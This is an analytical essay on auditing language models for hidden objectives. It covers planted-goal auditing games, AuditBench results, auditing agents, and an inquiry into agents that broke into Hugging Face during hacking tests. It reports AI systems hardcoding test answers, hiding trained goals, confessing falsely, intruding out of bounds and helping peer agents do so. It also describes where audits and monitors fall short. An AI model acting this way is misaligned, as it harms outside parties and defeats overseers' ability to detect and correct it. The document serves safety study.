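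Sparse autoencoders did better on a different kind of query. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a less technical account of the study, gives the example of the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features connected with reward-model biases are active alongside those about cooking, and changing the activity of the bias features affects whether the model adds the chocolate. An internal signal can therefore connect an odd behavior to its cause even when the two have no words in common. Marks and colleagues tried this after the game, when they already knew the answer, so it is unclear whether a blinded team would have followed the signal.

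The game was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data explicitly described the biases behind the objective. Normally, a model's goals may arise from many influences that no single document describes.

### An AI investigator with ten guesses

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start afresh each time. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used this to compare auditing methods across 56 models. They trained 14 behaviors into four models each. The behaviors included flattering the user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The four models covered each combination of two kinds of training material, documents describing the behavior or conversations demonstrating it, and two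 ways of training the model not to confess.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target, using whatever extra tool the researchers had given it, and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behavior. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
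| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of the target's behavior in a fixed set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the target continue a piece of text | About 35% |
| Chat, plus the same tool with a second model writing a varied batch of up to 100 texts | 58.0% |

The investigator had ten guesses. Someone with the list of 14 behaviors could name ten at random, without looking at the model, and succeed 71 percent of the time. The investigator did not have the list, and even with the best tool it succeeded less often than that. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in thinking of the right behavior.

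The last two rows of the table suggest that the improvement came from variety. The text tool hardly helped when the investigator had to write the texts itself, and in two thirds of those runs the investigator never used the tool. But the improvement was mostly on models trained on documents, where the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with the best tool. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Models whose hidden goals are not described in their training data may be more like the hardest group.

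The summaries hurt overall because they directed the investigator's attention. Most of the scenarios offered the target a chance to commit serious sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. English GPs did somewhat better when given a list of possible diagnoses, but their list always included the right one.

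Some tools produced false confessions. One pushed a target's internal activity toward honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent because targets often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor who believes whatever a model confesses may therefore adopt a false hypothesis about its goal.

### Checking an answer and thinking of one

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis when there are many possibilities. Their main example is a model that cheats on impossible programming problems. It copies the expected answers used to test its program into the program itself and presents the result as a complete solution.

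When the investigator examined this model with a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already suspected cheating could have used this clue to give the model an impossible problem and read the program it wrote. Instead, the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behavior. Investigators also mislabeled a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, calling the behavior sycophancy even though the summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly.

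Part of the evidence that checking is easy comes from a separate test, in which Sheshadri and colleagues told a language model the true behavior and asked whether a tool's output pointed toward it. This test is generous because clues look more obvious to anyone who knows the answer, as they did to the specialists who reviewed diagnostic errors. The model that judged the clues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also more capable than the investigator. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same clues, so the gap between checking and generating may be smaller than these results suggest. The programming example is still convincing because the investigators were looking at the right subject but did not form a specific enough claim about it.

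AuditBench also doesn't require an investigator to hypothesize about a model's goal. The investigator succeeds if it notices that a model copies the expected answers into its programs, and it doesn't need to work out whether the model does this out of habit or to get a good score. In the game Marks and colleagues ran, by contrast, a team had to find the reason that connected the model's behaviors.

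### Audits by agents

In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents for auditing, and one agent worked on the same reward-model case as the four human teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. The first investigates a model using chat, training data and internal signals. It found the hidden goal, although an unofficial summary of the paper gives its success rate as only 13 percent. The second builds tests for a behavior that a researcher has already named. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten planted behaviors.

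In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues also tested for false alarms. They reported that a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. AuditBench has no harmless models, and it doesn't penalize the nine or ten wrong guesses an investigator makes about each target, though somebody would have to check them all in a real audit.

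The experiment used only five models, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. Sabotage is also one of the first things a safety auditor would think of, so the experiment measures how well an auditor recognizes a familiar goal and provides little evidence of how well one thinks of an unfamiliar one.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted a goal in the agents, so there was no known answer against which to check explanations of their behavior.

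The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives an early explanation, attributed to OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was asking companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents. In August, two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in the workings of the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

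| Evidence | To steal answers | To learn how the scorer worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents looked for records of other test runs | Fits | Fits |
| They had already found a way to work out the flag for any of their tasks | Fits poorly | Fits |
| They thought the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Many were confident that their own task was impossible | Fits poorly | Fits |

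The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would examine the record of how they got the flag. They were wrong, and OpenAI would have accepted the flags they already had. Given their belief, more answers would not have helped them much, but information about the scorer might have. The agents also wrote, in their reasoning and in messages to one another, that they hoped to find clues about the scorer. An investigator who knew only that agents facing a test had broken into a company with test data would naturally suspect them of stealing answers. To prefer the hypothesis that they wanted information about the scorer, the investigator had to learn what the agents already had and what they believed.

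This explanation fits some agents better than others. One agent that coordinated much of the work also hoped that the programs under attack were running on Hugging Face's computers, so that the agents could replace them with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this, as one would expect if that had been its aim. Agents that joined later often recognized that the attack was out of bounds, but they expected it to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain this inclination, but the inquiry did not cover training.

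A stolen solution could also have helped an agent whose task was possible, so theft may still explain some of what happened. Wijk and colleagues say only that interest in the scorer seems to have been the primary motive. Neither hypothesis explains why an agent would want to know about the scorer. It might be pursuing a high score, determined to finish any task it receives, or responding to other agents' requests for help. The inquiry offers some evidence for the last reason but does not settle how the three fit together.

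The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not question the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. According to a footnote in the METR edition, they also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a collective project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

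### Which parts of the search are systematic

Auditors now have procedures for several parts of the search. They can have a program write a large and varied set of inputs, which raised the success rate on AuditBench from 35.5 to 58.0 percent. They can search the training data by keyword or meaning, which lets them find a few hundred revealing passages among millions. They can also rank a model's internal features by how active they are and examine them in that order, as Team 1 did. Other people can repeat these steps, and programs can do much of the work.

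These procedures produce clues, but nobody has a comparable procedure for choosing the terms in which to describe goals. DENDRAL could list every structure a formula allowed because chemists had agreed on the parts and how they connect. Researchers have no agreed list of parts for goals. AuditBench's 14 behaviors include a style of conversation, a political preference and a rule that applies only to employees of one company. Goals can also be described more or less generally. "Adds chocolate to recipes", "tells others what they want to hear" and "does whatever it believes reward models rate highly" were all reasonable descriptions of the model in the auditing game. The organizers could say which one counted as the answer because they had designed the model. In the Hugging Face case, no one could say how general the right answer should be.

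There is also no procedure for turning a clue into the right claim. Team 4 had good reason to expect a hypothesis about sycophancy, and Hanson thought scientists can have this kind of reason before they find the particular hypothesis. But that did not settle whom the model was sycophantic toward. The teams that looked for codes in atomic numbers had a definite clue but were wrong about what kind of clue it was. Access to training data helped the successful teams because the invented documents stated most of the hypothesis. Without such a document, people have to rely on their intuitions about motives, which may not apply to language models.

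### What planted goals cannot measure

Because someone has to think of a goal before planting it, a success rate on planted goals measures how well auditors find goals people have already thought of. It cannot measure how well they would find goals nobody has thought of. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives in a new setting. The objective planted in the auditing game was even familiar to specialists. Since at least 2021, researchers had been writing about models that exploit their graders' errors, and three of the four auditing teams worked at the company that planted the objective.

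An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden objective that was there, as Dellsén argued about searches for rival theories. Suppose half of all models have no hidden objective, and an audit finds 58 percent of the hidden objectives that exist. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has none rises from 50 to about 70 percent. But if the hidden objectives are of a kind nobody has thought of, and the audit would find only 10 percent of them, the probability rises only to about 53 percent. These cases are made up, but they show how much depends on the share of such objectives an audit would find, which no auditing game can measure. AuditBench may also score an unexpected discovery as a failure, because its models kept whatever quirks they had before the training that planted the target behavior, and an investigator that reports one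 of these quirks instead gets no credit.

The best reply is that the auditors did not know the planted goal either. They had no list of possible goals and had to form the hypothesis from the evidence. Their methods also do not require anyone to guess the goal in advance, because a feature can be active, or a revealing passage can be in the training data, whether or not anyone has thought of the goal behind it. The three successful teams started from harmless oddities, or from a general question about concerning behavior, and arrived at an objective that explained more than 50 behaviors.

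Auditors have also found things that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its third agent, which holds hundreds of conversations, found what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude 4, a tendency for some conversations to drift into spiritual themes. Wijk and colleagues inferred a motive other than the obvious one, with no known answer to check it against.

This reply shows that auditing can go beyond a fixed list, and that auditing games test more than recognition. But it does not provide the missing success rate. People noticed the spiritual conversations because they were strange to read, and could follow the agents at Hugging Face because the agents wrote down their reasoning. A goal that leads to ordinary good behavior in every test gives auditors much less to notice. An auditor who picks up a signal from such a goal still has to describe it in terms of goals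 people already understand.

Researchers could get some indirect evidence by planting goals that differ in how familiar they are to auditors. People from outside AI safety could design some of the goals, and a separate group could rate how closely each one resembles anything in the field's literature. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on six of the 14 behaviors, so they could already make a rough comparison by checking whether the tools do worse on the other eight. If success falls steeply as goals become less familiar, auditors should put little trust in an audit that finds nothing. If it barely falls, they would have some reason to expect their methods to work on goals that nobody has conceived, although people would have conceived every goal in the experiment.
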